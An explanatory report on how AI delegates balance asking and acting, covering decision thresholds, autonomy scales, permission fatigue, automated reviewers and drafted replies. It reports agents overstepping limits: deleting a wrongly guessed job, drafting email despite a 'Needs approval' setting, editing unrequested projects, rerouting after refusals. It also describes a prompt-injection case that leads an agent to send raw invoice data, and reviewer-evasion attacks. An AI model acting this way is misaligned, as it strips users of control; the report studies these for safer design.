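# How an AI delegate can act for its user without asking every time: drafts, undo windows, batched questions, notices and standing mandates

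## What choice does an AI delegate face, and what does it mean for its user to stay in control?

An AI delegate is software that acts for one person, guided by a prediction of what that person would choose. It might move a meeting, answer an email, reorder coffee or book a train, and the person bears the consequences when the prediction is wrong. In the simplest design, the delegate faces an ask-or-act choice before each action: it can stop and ask for permission, or go ahead. Under per-action approval, the delegate always asks, and the user allows or refuses every action just before it happens. A delegate that never asks will sooner or later overreach, which means going beyond what the user asked for or authorised, whether or not the action turns out well.

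Commercial products fall at different points between the two. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a survey of 30 deployed agents, records that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent needed the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, worked on its own once the user had given it a task. Twenty of the 30 agents had a documented way for the user to pause or stop them. Four had no documented way, although they ran autonomously.

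### The threshold for acting

The classic rule for this choice comes from Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which described LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's Outlook email program. LookOut scanned each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI systems that take the initiative, still treats this line of work as the closest earlier account of when a system should interrupt.

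Horvitz starts with action and inaction alone. The user either wants the action or does not, and the system either acts or does not, which makes four outcomes. Each outcome gets a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. Write p for the probability that the user wants the action. The expected utility of each option is then the average of its two outcomes, weighted by how likely they are:

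- acting: p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)
- doing nothing: p × u(nothing, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(nothing, unwanted)

Plotted against p, each expression is a straight line, and the two lines cross once. To find the crossing, set the expressions equal and solve for p. Let B be the benefit of a wanted action, u(act, wanted) − u(nothing, wanted), and let L be the loss from an unwanted one, u(nothing, unwanted) − u(act, unwanted). Then:

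threshold = L / (L + B)

The delegate should act only when it is sure enough that the user wants the action. If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, that threshold is 75%. Horvitz points out that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is deep in other work, so the threshold rises. It falls when the user is in a hurry, because a missed action then does more harm.

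Asking adds a third line to the graph. It usually beats acting when the user does not want the action, since a needless question is a smaller nuisance than a needless deed, and it usually loses to acting when the user does want it. Take a reply that accepts a meeting invitation, with made-up utilities:

| Option | User wants to accept | User does not want to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Send the acceptance | 1.0 | 0.0 |
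| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Ask first | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Without the last row, L is 1.0, B is 0.6 and the single threshold is 62.5%. With it there are two thresholds. Asking becomes better than doing nothing at about 17%, and sending becomes better than asking at 90%, so the delegate should ask between those thresholds. Here a question is a loss of 0.1 to the user. If that loss rises to 0.3, the range for asking shrinks to between 50% and 70%. At 0.375 the range disappears, leaving the single threshold of 62.5%.

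The rule is harder for a delegate to apply than the original setting suggested, for two reasons. First, the utilities for asking assume that the user reads the question and answers it with care, which becomes less likely with approval fatigue, the decline in attention as permission requests accumulate. Second, LookOut's mistakes did little harm. Even when it "acted", it left an appointment on the screen for the user to edit and save, so the worst outcome was an unwanted window. A delegate that sends the acceptance to the other party faces a much larger L.

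### What the rule leaves out

The utility of an unwanted action depends on whether it can still be stopped or reversed. Suppose the user can withdraw the acceptance with little trouble, so that sending it wrongly has a utility of 0.8 instead of 0. The threshold between asking and sending then falls from 90% to 50%, assuming the user notices every mistake. If the user notices only half, the average utility of a wrong acceptance is 0.4 and the threshold rises to about 83%. The freedom that an undo option gives the delegate therefore depends on the catch rate, the share of unwanted actions that the user notices and stops or reverses in time. A system can also delay an action's outward effect, for instance by keeping a message in the outbox for ten minutes. The four outcomes don't include this state, in which the delegate has done its work but nobody outside has been affected.

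*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) extends Horvitz's one-off comparison to a sequence of moments, at each of which the delegate can stay silent, ask, assist (with a suggestion or a draft, say) or act. The value of silence then includes the option to watch longer and step in later, so a delegate can be right to hold off even where the one-off comparison favours acting. Questions can wait too. A delegate need not interrupt its user's work this afternoon to ask whether to renew a magazine subscription next month.

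Meanwhile, the delegate can try to find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) gives a mathematical model of an agent that may search for missing information before asking a person. In this model, the best policy is to search until a set number of attempts have failed and then ask. That number grows with the penalty for asking. In one worked case, the agent asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less in the model's units, after three failures when it is 8, and after six when it is 60.

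Unlike time and reversibility, earlier permission does not belong among the utilities. In Horvitz's calculation, a high enough probability can justify any action. Tang and colleagues first remove every action that the user has not authorised or that carries too great a risk of severe loss, then compare the values of the rest. A separate record lists what the user has permitted, for what purpose and until when, and only a verified act of consent or withdrawal can change it. A delegate that is 99% sure its user wants a $900 flight may therefore ask about the flight but may not buy it without authorisation. This guards against the delegate treating a long run of accepted suggestions as permission. LookOut did offer a limited form of advance permission, since its users could set the two thresholds themselves.

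The rule also treats each decision separately. In many errands the steps depend on each other, so a wrong date at the second step makes the hotel, taxi and restaurant bookings wrong too. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) make this objection to Horvitz's model in *When Should Users Check?*. Their own model places checkpoints along a task to minimise the expected total time, including the time spent redoing steps. They tested it with 48 people who supervised agents and repaired the agents' mistakes. Compared with a single check at the end, the intermediate checks cut completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Unlike these participants, who were there to supervise, a delegate's user is usually busy with something else.

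An AI delegate can have more than two options. *What Don't I Know About User's Preferences?* (2026) lists six for future assistants: perform a low-risk action, suggest it, ask, keep observing, pick a reversible alternative, or stay silent. For example, a home assistant might adjust the lights itself in a situation where it has often seen the user's preference, but only suggest the change in a new situation.

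### Levels of automation and of agent autonomy

Engineers described some of the middle ground long before there were email assistants. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied remotely controlled underwater vehicles and drew up a scale of ten levels, from a person doing the whole job to a computer doing it. Per-action approval is level 5, where the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6, the computer tells the person about the action in time to stop it, and proceeds unless they do. At level 7, it does the job and then must tell the person what it did. Above that, the person hears about the action only on request or when the computer decides to report it.

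A more recent scale starts from the user's role. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish five:

1. As an operator, the user plans and directs the work, and the agent helps on demand.
2. As a collaborator, the user shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time.
3. As a consultant, the user gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads.
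4. As an approver, the user hears from the agent only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on something consequential.
5. As an observer, the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and that is all.

Feng and colleagues use the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, to illustrate all five levels, keeping the model and tools the same. They argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is. For example, a very capable delegate can be designed to consult its user at every turn.

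The scale fits some designs poorly. A delegate that moves a meeting and gives the user an hour to reverse the change acts without involving the user, as at level 5, but the user can still change the outcome, which level 5 rules out. The scale records when the agent involves the user, not whether the action can be reversed. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026), which adapts Feng's levels for regulated industries, distinguishes whether a human must approve an action, which the designer decides, from whether anyone can undo it, which is a property of the action.

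Some schemes for practitioners already mix the two. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026) advises companies against a plain allowed-or-forbidden model. It puts drafting, preparing an action for approval, and executing reversible or low-risk actions "under policy and budget" on separate levels. In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco (2026) proposes a dial that the user sets separately for each kind of task. At its highest setting, the agent might dispute charges under $50 on its own and report afterwards. Yocco reports no experiment testing this design advice.

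### Four parts of control

Both scales run along a single line, and a single line suggests that whatever the machine gains in autonomy the person loses in control. Shneiderman (2020) rejects that picture. He treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for a high degree of both. To judge whether a particular delegate manages it, "control" has to be broken down into things that a user either has or lacks. Four matter here:

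- **Deciding beforehand.** The user settles whether a particular action happens before it takes effect.
- **Knowing what was done.** The user can find out what the delegate did, soon enough and clearly enough to respond.
- **Being able to reverse it.** The user can cancel the action or restore the earlier state at little cost.
- **Setting the limits.** The user determines which kinds of action the delegate may take at all, and up to what amount.

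In practice, a user can have one of these without the others. Someone who approves a non-refundable ticket makes the decision beforehand but can't reverse it afterward. With a full activity log, the user can know what the delegate did, but that is little help with an email that a client has already read. A spending cap limits what the delegate can spend, but doesn't ensure that the user would have wanted each purchase under it.

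Some evidence suggests that as people get used to an agent, they rely less on approving its actions in advance and more on interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, let it run with no manual approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns among new users to around 9% among experienced ones. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight means being able to step in when it matters, without having to approve every action. That is plausible for programmers who have the work open in front of them. But the interruption rate doesn't measure how many bad actions they missed, and someone who is in a meeting while their delegate answers email is less able to interrupt.

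### Five designs between asking and acting

Five designs avoid a simple choice between asking and acting by changing when the user decides. With a draft for approval, the delegate finishes work that takes effect only when the user approves it. An undo window is a set period in which the user can cancel or reverse an action with little effort or expense. In batched review, the delegate saves its questions for one scheduled session. With an after-the-fact notice, the delegate acts first and then reports what it did. A standing mandate is a rule, agreed in advance, that lets the delegate take a class of actions within stated limits. A budget is a mandate whose limit is a quantity, such as dollars per month.

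| Design | When the user decides | If the user does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Draft for approval | After the work is finished, before it takes effect | The draft stays where it is and nothing goes out |
| Undo window | In a set period after the delegate acts, or before it releases a held effect | The action stands, or the held effect goes out |
| Batched review | At a scheduled session, on many questions together | The questions stay open and the actions wait |
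| After-the-fact notice | After the action has taken effect, if the user objects | The action stands |
| Standing mandate or budget | Before any particular action comes up | The delegate keeps acting within the limits |

The right-hand column shows how the designs differ when the user doesn't respond. If the user ignores a draft or a batch of questions, the delegate stops and the work is left undone. Under an undo window, a notice or a mandate, the delegate goes ahead without a response.

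### A week of forty actions

This report compares the designs using the example of a delegate that handles 40 actions a week for one person: 20 calendar changes, 12 email replies, 6 purchases under $50 each, and 2 nonrefundable bookings. If the user had to approve each action, they would get 40 requests a week, or about 2,080 a year.

The consequences of a mistake differ across the four kinds of action. The user can usually move a calendar entry back, though other people may already have seen the new time. A shop will often cancel or take back a small purchase, and the six together cannot cost more than $300. Once the recipient has read an email, the sender can only send a correction. This is an example of compensation, a second action that makes up for one that nobody can undo. The user cannot recover the money spent on a non-refundable booking.

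By that count, 14 of the 40 actions, or 35%, are irreversible once they take effect. In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by agents built on its models, Anthropic classed only 0.8% as irreversible, such as an email to a customer. Almost half of that sample was software engineering, so the figure is a poor guide to a personal delegate, whose work is largely dealing with other people. If the delegate predicts its user's wishes correctly nine times in ten, it will get about four actions wrong in an average week. Misplaced calendar entries take a few minutes to fix, but a mistaken booking can cost the user the whole fare.

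## Does asking before every action keep the user in control?

If the user had to approve all 40 actions, they could in principle stop all four of the week's mistakes before they took effect. In practice, the benefit depends on the share of mistakes they catch. A user who approves every request spends time on the approvals without preventing any mistakes.

Most of the evidence comes from programming agents, which have been sending their users many permission requests for some time. It concerns commands and files, so applying it to tasks like booking dinners and train tickets takes some care.

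### How people answer permission requests

Claude Code used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic explained why it abandoned that default in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of these requests, but they rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks.

A 97% approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless and an attentive user would approve nearly all of them. The same rate would be a worse sign for the delegate, because a user who refuses 3% of 40 weekly requests refuses an average of 1.2 a week. Even if every refusal stopped one of the week's four mistakes, the user would catch at most 30% of them.

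Many users had stopped answering permission requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of people actively using the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a request. Only 5% allowed every command, but another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which Anthropic regards as nearly the same. About 62% had either used the mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 user reports, found the same habit in 80 of them. These users accepted the risk because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. Asking too often can therefore lead users to let the agent act without asking at all.

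For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more about how they handle agents' permission requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, which the researchers think is probably an underestimate. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% of respondents said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they looked harder at unexpected ones.

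Salerno and colleagues also warn against treating repeated approvals as preferences, since users may approve things out of habit or because of a deadline. A delegate that learns from its user's answers may conclude that the user likes early meetings after they absent-mindedly approve a dozen that start before 9 a.m.

### One dangerous command among many

To measure how many bad requests people miss, someone has to plant a request known to be bad, because an approval rate can't show this. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Only the text of the request changed, so approving it did no damage.

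Of the 1,053 testers, 143 refused the command, a catch rate of 13.6%. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts. Each tester met only one planted command, so these figures compare different people at different points in a session, but the decline is consistent with approval fatigue.

But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because about five in six testers missed the command even early on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) offers another explanation, that an agent's user has to pursue their own goal while judging whether each step is accurate and safe and what it might lead to. A permission request arrives when the user is thinking about the goal.

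There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% directly to a personal delegate. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits if its agent can work longer without stopping. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. A shell command can also be hard to read even for a programmer, while anyone can read a delegate's request to "accept dinner with Dana, Friday at 7", and the user knows best whether they are free on Friday. But an unwanted dinner doesn't look dangerous, so nothing in the request would make an inattentive user stop.

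If the figure did apply to the user in the example, they would stop 28 of the delegate's 208 mistakes a year, or about one every two weeks. They might do better because they get only forty requests a week, whereas Anthropic describes developers who face dozens or hundreds a day.

### Earlier evidence from phones and browsers

People were clicking through permission requests well before AI agents. Android phones once showed users a list of the permissions an app required before they installed it. For *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the list. Egelman (2012), one of the researchers, reported in slides that 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

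People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. *Revisiting the Design Agenda for Privacy Notices and Security Warnings* (2023) describes brain-imaging research in which activity in the visual processing centre dropped as people repeatedly saw the same security warning. Attention recovered after a period without the warnings, and changing their appearance slowed the decline.

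The recovery is encouraging for a delegate that asks a few times a day, because its user gets breaks that a programmer in a long session does not. But habits can carry over to similar settings, so someone who has spent years dismissing cookie banners and browser warnings may treat the delegate's first request the same way.

### Replacing the user with an automated reviewer

Anthropic responded to its findings by removing most of the questions. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans started in "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions. In late October the company began extending this default beyond programming to most of its Claude apps. Users can still switch back to manual approval, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

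Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, describes the mechanism. Actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead without review. Edits inside the project folder also skip review, because the user can inspect them afterwards through version control. Everything else goes to the reviewing model, which first makes a quick yes-or-no decision. This first pass is tuned to block when in doubt, and only the actions it flags get a second, slower review.

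The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve a bad action. Its instructions are to check whether the user authorised the action, which is a stricter test than whether it would help. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", meaning a computing job, and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The reviewer is meant to block this, since the user may have meant another job. A personal delegate could make the same mistake with "cancel my appointment".

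When an action is blocked, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The reviewer saw the same commands as the 1,053 testers and blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and its performance didn't decline as sessions got longer. It stopped 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers stopped only 6 that it had let through. Adding the testers' checks to the reviewer's would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

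The reviewer did less well on real overreach. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 cases where an employee's agent had gone beyond what the employee wanted, and it missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The sample of 52 is small and Anthropic has since strengthened the reviewer, but the company wrote that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review where the stakes are high.

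Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode was not yet the default, so the two groups of users may have been doing different kinds of work.

### Is the user still in control?

The reviewer is clearly better than an inattentive person at stopping dangerous commands, so the user is safer. But the user no longer decides on each action before it happens, which was the one part of control that per-action approval was supposed to guarantee.

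The user still has some power to set limits. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that an "ask" rule for a particular kind of command always brings the request to the user, and a "deny" rule always blocks it, whatever the reviewer would have decided. A limit that the user only mentions in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", is less secure. The reviewer enforces it, but the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation and drops the message that contained it.

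The automated reviewer's main job is to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or outside the area the user has marked as trusted. The user of a personal delegate mostly wants to stop actions that are harmless but unwanted. For example, accepting a dinner invitation is a mistake if the user has been avoiding the host for months. To catch it, a reviewer would have to predict the user's wishes, which the delegate has already tried to do. A second prediction can catch slips, such as a wrong date or the wrong Dana. But if both models rely on the same messages, both will lack information the user never wrote down, so the reviewer will be less able than the user to recognize an unwanted action.

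Users may also not know whether they or an AI reviewer is approving an action. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended either to ask often or to rely on an AI reviewer that the user could barely see or control. With the Claude chatbot set to "Needs approval", they watched it create an email draft without asking. When they asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their prompt. The only way they found to stop this was to revoke its access to the tool. An unsent draft does little harm, but a user who chooses "Needs approval" will reasonably believe that they are approving the agent's actions. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, kept its automated reviewer off by default and had a visible switch to turn it on.

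Willison (2026), in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, distrusts AI-based protection against malicious instructions because it doesn't behave the same way every time. He prefers a sandbox, an enclosed environment that firmly limits which files and network connections an agent can use. A sandbox suits code better than errands, though, because a delegate has to reach the outside world to book a train.

### Showing the consequence instead of the command

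One problem with permission requests is that they describe the next step but not what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command for clearing out old build files. In one project it deletes only those files, but in another with different settings it deletes the source code and its history. No reviewer, human or machine, could tell from the text of the command which would happen.

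The Caper system runs each command in a sandbox first, gives an AI reviewer a short report of what changed, and then keeps or rolls back the result. On tasks with harm hidden inside an innocent-looking tool, Caper had harmful outcomes in 7.8% of cases, compared with at least 35.3% for the six existing systems tested. It blocked only 1.0% of the matching harmless tasks. A delegate can't test an email to a client this way, but it can describe the likely consequence before sending it.

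Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested whether such a description helps human reviewers. In their main example, a user asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A document containing malicious instructions leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so the request seems fine. A reviewer can see the problem only by connecting the request with the earlier copying and the user's original restriction.

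The researchers recruited 80 unpaid volunteers and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Every participant judged 12 requests, six legitimate and six that broke the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
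| The same, with the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a log of all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts as in the log version, organised around a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The last interface showed a quote of the user's restriction, the exact file and recipient, and a plain statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The statement linked to the steps behind it, but the reviewer had to judge whether the restriction had been broken.

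Most of the improvement came from giving people the relevant facts. It is uncertain whether organising those facts helped further. After statistical adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The consequence statement made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps; reviewers approved 7 of 30 such violations with each interface.

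Better information also made people refuse more legitimate requests. Suppose these rates held for the delegate's 40 actions a week, 36 of them right and 4 wrong. With the short description, the user would stop 1.8 mistakes and refuse 3 good actions, spending about 11 minutes. With the consequence statement, they would stop 3 mistakes and refuse 5 good actions, spending about 22 minutes. The extra time and refusals are worth it if the mistake is a non-refundable fare, but hard to justify if it is a calendar entry that takes a minute to fix.

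These rates are probably too favourable, because half of the requests in the experiment were bad. Even with the worst interface, participants caught 45% of the unsafe requests, over three times the rate in Anthropic's study, where each tester saw only one bad request per session. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people answering requests one by one approved 40.3% of the overreaching actions, so they caught about 60%. The tasks and participants differed too much for a strict comparison, but people who often see bad requests have more reason to keep looking for them. As a delegate improves, its mistakes become rarer, so its user has less reason to look for them. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare, and call for studies that vary their frequency.

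A consequence statement also has to be true. If the delegate writes it, the misunderstanding that caused a mistake can also make the description of that mistake falsely reassuring. Hossain and colleagues therefore take the facts from a separate record of what the agent did. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind also anticipate attacks that wear reviewers down with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries.

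### When asking works

Requests are most useful when they are rare. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates this with two systems, one that sends its human reviewer five actions a day and another that sends five hundred. The second reviewer nominally has more oversight, but by the three-hundredth harmless request they are primed to click "approve", so a malicious one gets through. The decline in Anthropic's tester study is consistent with this. A delegate should therefore ask only before actions where a mistake is expensive and permanent. In the example week, those are the two non-refundable bookings. Asking only about them would reduce the number of requests from 2,080 a year to 104, which would take the user about a minute a week at half a minute each.

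The request should also state the consequence in terms the user cares about. "Pay $240 for the 7:10 train on Thursday, no refund, arriving 20 minutes after your meeting starts" gives the user a reason to refuse that "Submit payment form?" leaves out. Salerno and colleagues recommend that the request show whether and how the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings when they can't.

Where several actions belong together, the delegate can ask about the whole plan. For a work trip, it might present the train, the hotel, two moved meetings and a message to the client on one page. One request then replaces five, and the user can see that the hotel is for the wrong night, which neither the hotel request nor the train request would show alone. A refusal is also clearer when it covers the whole plan. One programmer told Salerno and colleagues that after several refusals, the agent stopped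 asking and took another route, and it was unclear whether that route respected the refusals. Similarly, a user who doesn't want to travel at all can make that clear by rejecting the plan, whereas refusing only a $240 train may lead the delegate to look for a $220 one.

Anthropic's 39% rejection rate suggests that people do engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how often they catch mistakes, because some users may only have wanted a different approach. Approving a plan also keeps the user in control only to the extent that the delegate follows it. Another programmer asked an agent to change one project and found that it had changed others in the same workspace. If the fare rises or the hotel is full, the delegate has to check with the user before departing from the approved plan. On long tasks, the scheduled checks that Zhou and colleagues tested can catch an error before later steps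 build on it.

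## Does approving a draft leave the decision with the user?

A draft for approval is finished work, such as a reply to a client that the delegate has written but not sent, whereas a plan only describes what the delegate intends to do. The user can approve the draft, edit it or throw it away. Outside email, a delegate can fill in a booking form up to the payment button, or put a proposed meeting in the calendar without inviting anyone. LookOut's half-finished appointments were drafts in this sense.

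A yes-or-no prompt such as "Reply to Dana about the report?" only describes the reply, while a draft shows the user the words Dana will read. If the draft promises the report by Wednesday and the user needs until Friday, they can see the mistake and correct the day in a few seconds, instead of having to refuse and explain. The delegate can also see from the correction exactly what was wrong.

The draft has to include everything that will be sent. In the case of the auditor and the invoice rows, the problem was in the attachment, so checking the covering email alone might not have revealed it. The delegate must also send the approved version unchanged.

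Approving a draft takes the user more time than answering a permission prompt. They can answer a prompt at a glance, but they have to read a draft and compare it with what they would have said.

### What the students objected to

People seem to want to see an email before an agent sends it. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) gave 20 computer science students five everyday tasks to do with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send email. After each task, the students rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

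| Task | Stakes, as the researchers classed them | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a tuition deadline in a folder | Low | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | Moderate | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | Moderate | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | Low | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | High | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

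OpenClaw sent the email without showing it first. All 20 students remarked on that, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. They didn't react this way to the submission check, though its stakes were higher, since the agent only named a file and the student could look at it before handing it in. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people withdraw trust when an action is both irreversible and visible to someone else. Their experiment can't show which of the two matters more, because the email differed from the other tasks in several ways.

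The researchers call the students' reaction "delegation regret", meaning that the user accepts that the agent did the job well but regrets that it acted without authorisation. One student wrote that the agent "did a good job with the information provided" but still thought it risky to let it send the email unchecked. In the scheduling task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file they hadn't asked for, although the schedule itself was useful.

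The email case is less clear-cut than the name suggests. Its success rating was above the middle of the scale but the lowest of the five, so some of the discontent may have been about quality. The task was also to write *and send* the email, so the agent did what it was told. One student conceded this but still wanted a check before "final actions like sending the email". The students had asked for an email to be sent without knowing what it would say, and they didn't regard the request as approval of the wording. That complaint is different from overreach as defined here.

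The study is small, and its participants all came from one department at one university. They did the tasks in the same order, so part of their reaction may have been surprise at the first action that sent something outside the computer. The students also knew the email went to a test account. Pochampally and colleagues expect stronger reactions if the email goes to a real professor, which seems reasonable. They tested only an agent that sent emails without a preview, so their results are evidence that people want to see a draft but don't show how carefully they would read it.

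### Drafted replies to patients

Hospitals have tried drafts on a much larger scale. Patients write to their doctors through an online portal, an AI model drafts the answer, and a doctor or nurse decides what to do with it. Most drafts in the early American trials went unused. *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024) reports that staff at UCHealth, a hospital system in Colorado, used 12% of 21,323 drafts. Eleven of the 12 nurses surveyed said the drafts let them reply more quickly, compared with 20 of the 43 doctors and other senior clinicians. Only five of those 43 said drafts rarely needed significant edits.

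Other hospitals had similar results. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists overall rates of draft use of 12%, 17.5% and 20% from live trials. In one trial, clinicians used 2.6% of the drafts with little or no editing.

Doctors at the university hospital in Groningen, in the Netherlands, were more willing to start from an AI draft. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) studied 919 replies by 100 of them. The doctors started from the draft in 58% of replies, but in more than half of those cases they replaced nearly all of it. Only about a quarter of all replies kept more than a tenth of the draft's wording.

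The Groningen study also timed the doctors, which makes the cost of reading visible:

| Median time | Blank reply | Draft, more than a tenth kept | Draft, nearly all replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before starting the reply | 34 s | 53 s | 54 s |
| Writing or editing | 88 s | 74 s | 100 s |
| Total | 157 s | 153 s | 171 s |

A usable draft saved doctors 14 seconds of writing but added 19 seconds before they began, so the total time was practically the same. The comparison is rough because the doctors chose when to use a draft and may have done so for particular kinds of message. They could also see the draft before choosing a blank reply, so the blank-reply times in the first column may include some time spent reading it.

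A New York health system did slightly better. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analyzed the activity logs of 75 staff and found that drafts shortened message turnaround by 6.76%. That is about 20 seconds per message, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, and the effort of reviewing drafts may cancel out the savings.

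Drafts can make work feel less burdensome without saving time. In one trial in Hu and colleagues' review, clinicians' scores for workload and exhaustion fell, although they spent as long as before on reading and writing. In *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern across 35 studies of drafted replies. Clinicians used few of the drafts, edited nearly all of those they used, and did not consistently save time, but many still felt less burdened. This may be because correcting a draft is easier than writing from scratch.

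Most of these trials used models from 2023 and 2024. A current model would write better drafts, but that would solve only part of the problem. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with the replies that experienced clinicians wrote to the same messages. Drafts from three models small enough for a hospital to run itself covered 26% of what the clinicians had written, and only 7% of the drafts' content matched anything in the clinicians' replies. Training the models on 144,000 earlier conversations raised the share of matching content to 15% but lowered coverage of the clinicians' replies to 16%. The drafts were especially weak at asking patients the follow-up questions a clinician would ask.

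Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) concludes that doctors may spend longer editing such drafts than writing their own. Seegmiller and colleagues inferred this from the amount of text doctors would have to change and did not time anyone. But the gap in content matters for a personal delegate too, because a large model trained on all of the user's old emails still doesn't know that they have lost interest in a skiing trip since last winter.

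### Good enough to send

When drafts are good, people stop editing them. In *Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025), nine eye doctors at an Indian hospital group answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited an AI draft directly, and a third told the AI what to change.

Doctors took 52 seconds on average to write from scratch. With a draft to edit directly, the average fell to 28 seconds, but they changed only 34 of the 144 drafts (23.6%). The drafts they changed took 50 seconds each, about as long as writing from scratch, so almost all of the time saved came from drafts they accepted unchanged. When a draft needed changes, giving the AI instructions took longer than editing directly, at 85 seconds, although doctors who worked on their phones preferred it to moving a cursor.

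The doctors spent roughly 21 seconds per unchanged draft, which is enough time to read a typical draft of about 60 words. They seem to have mostly read the drafts but judged them by a looser standard than their own writing. One doctor said of the drafts, "It changes our mindset." Another reviewed a draft that said patients could wash their hair a week after surgery. He would have said two weeks, but he left it unchanged because it was "not completely wrong".

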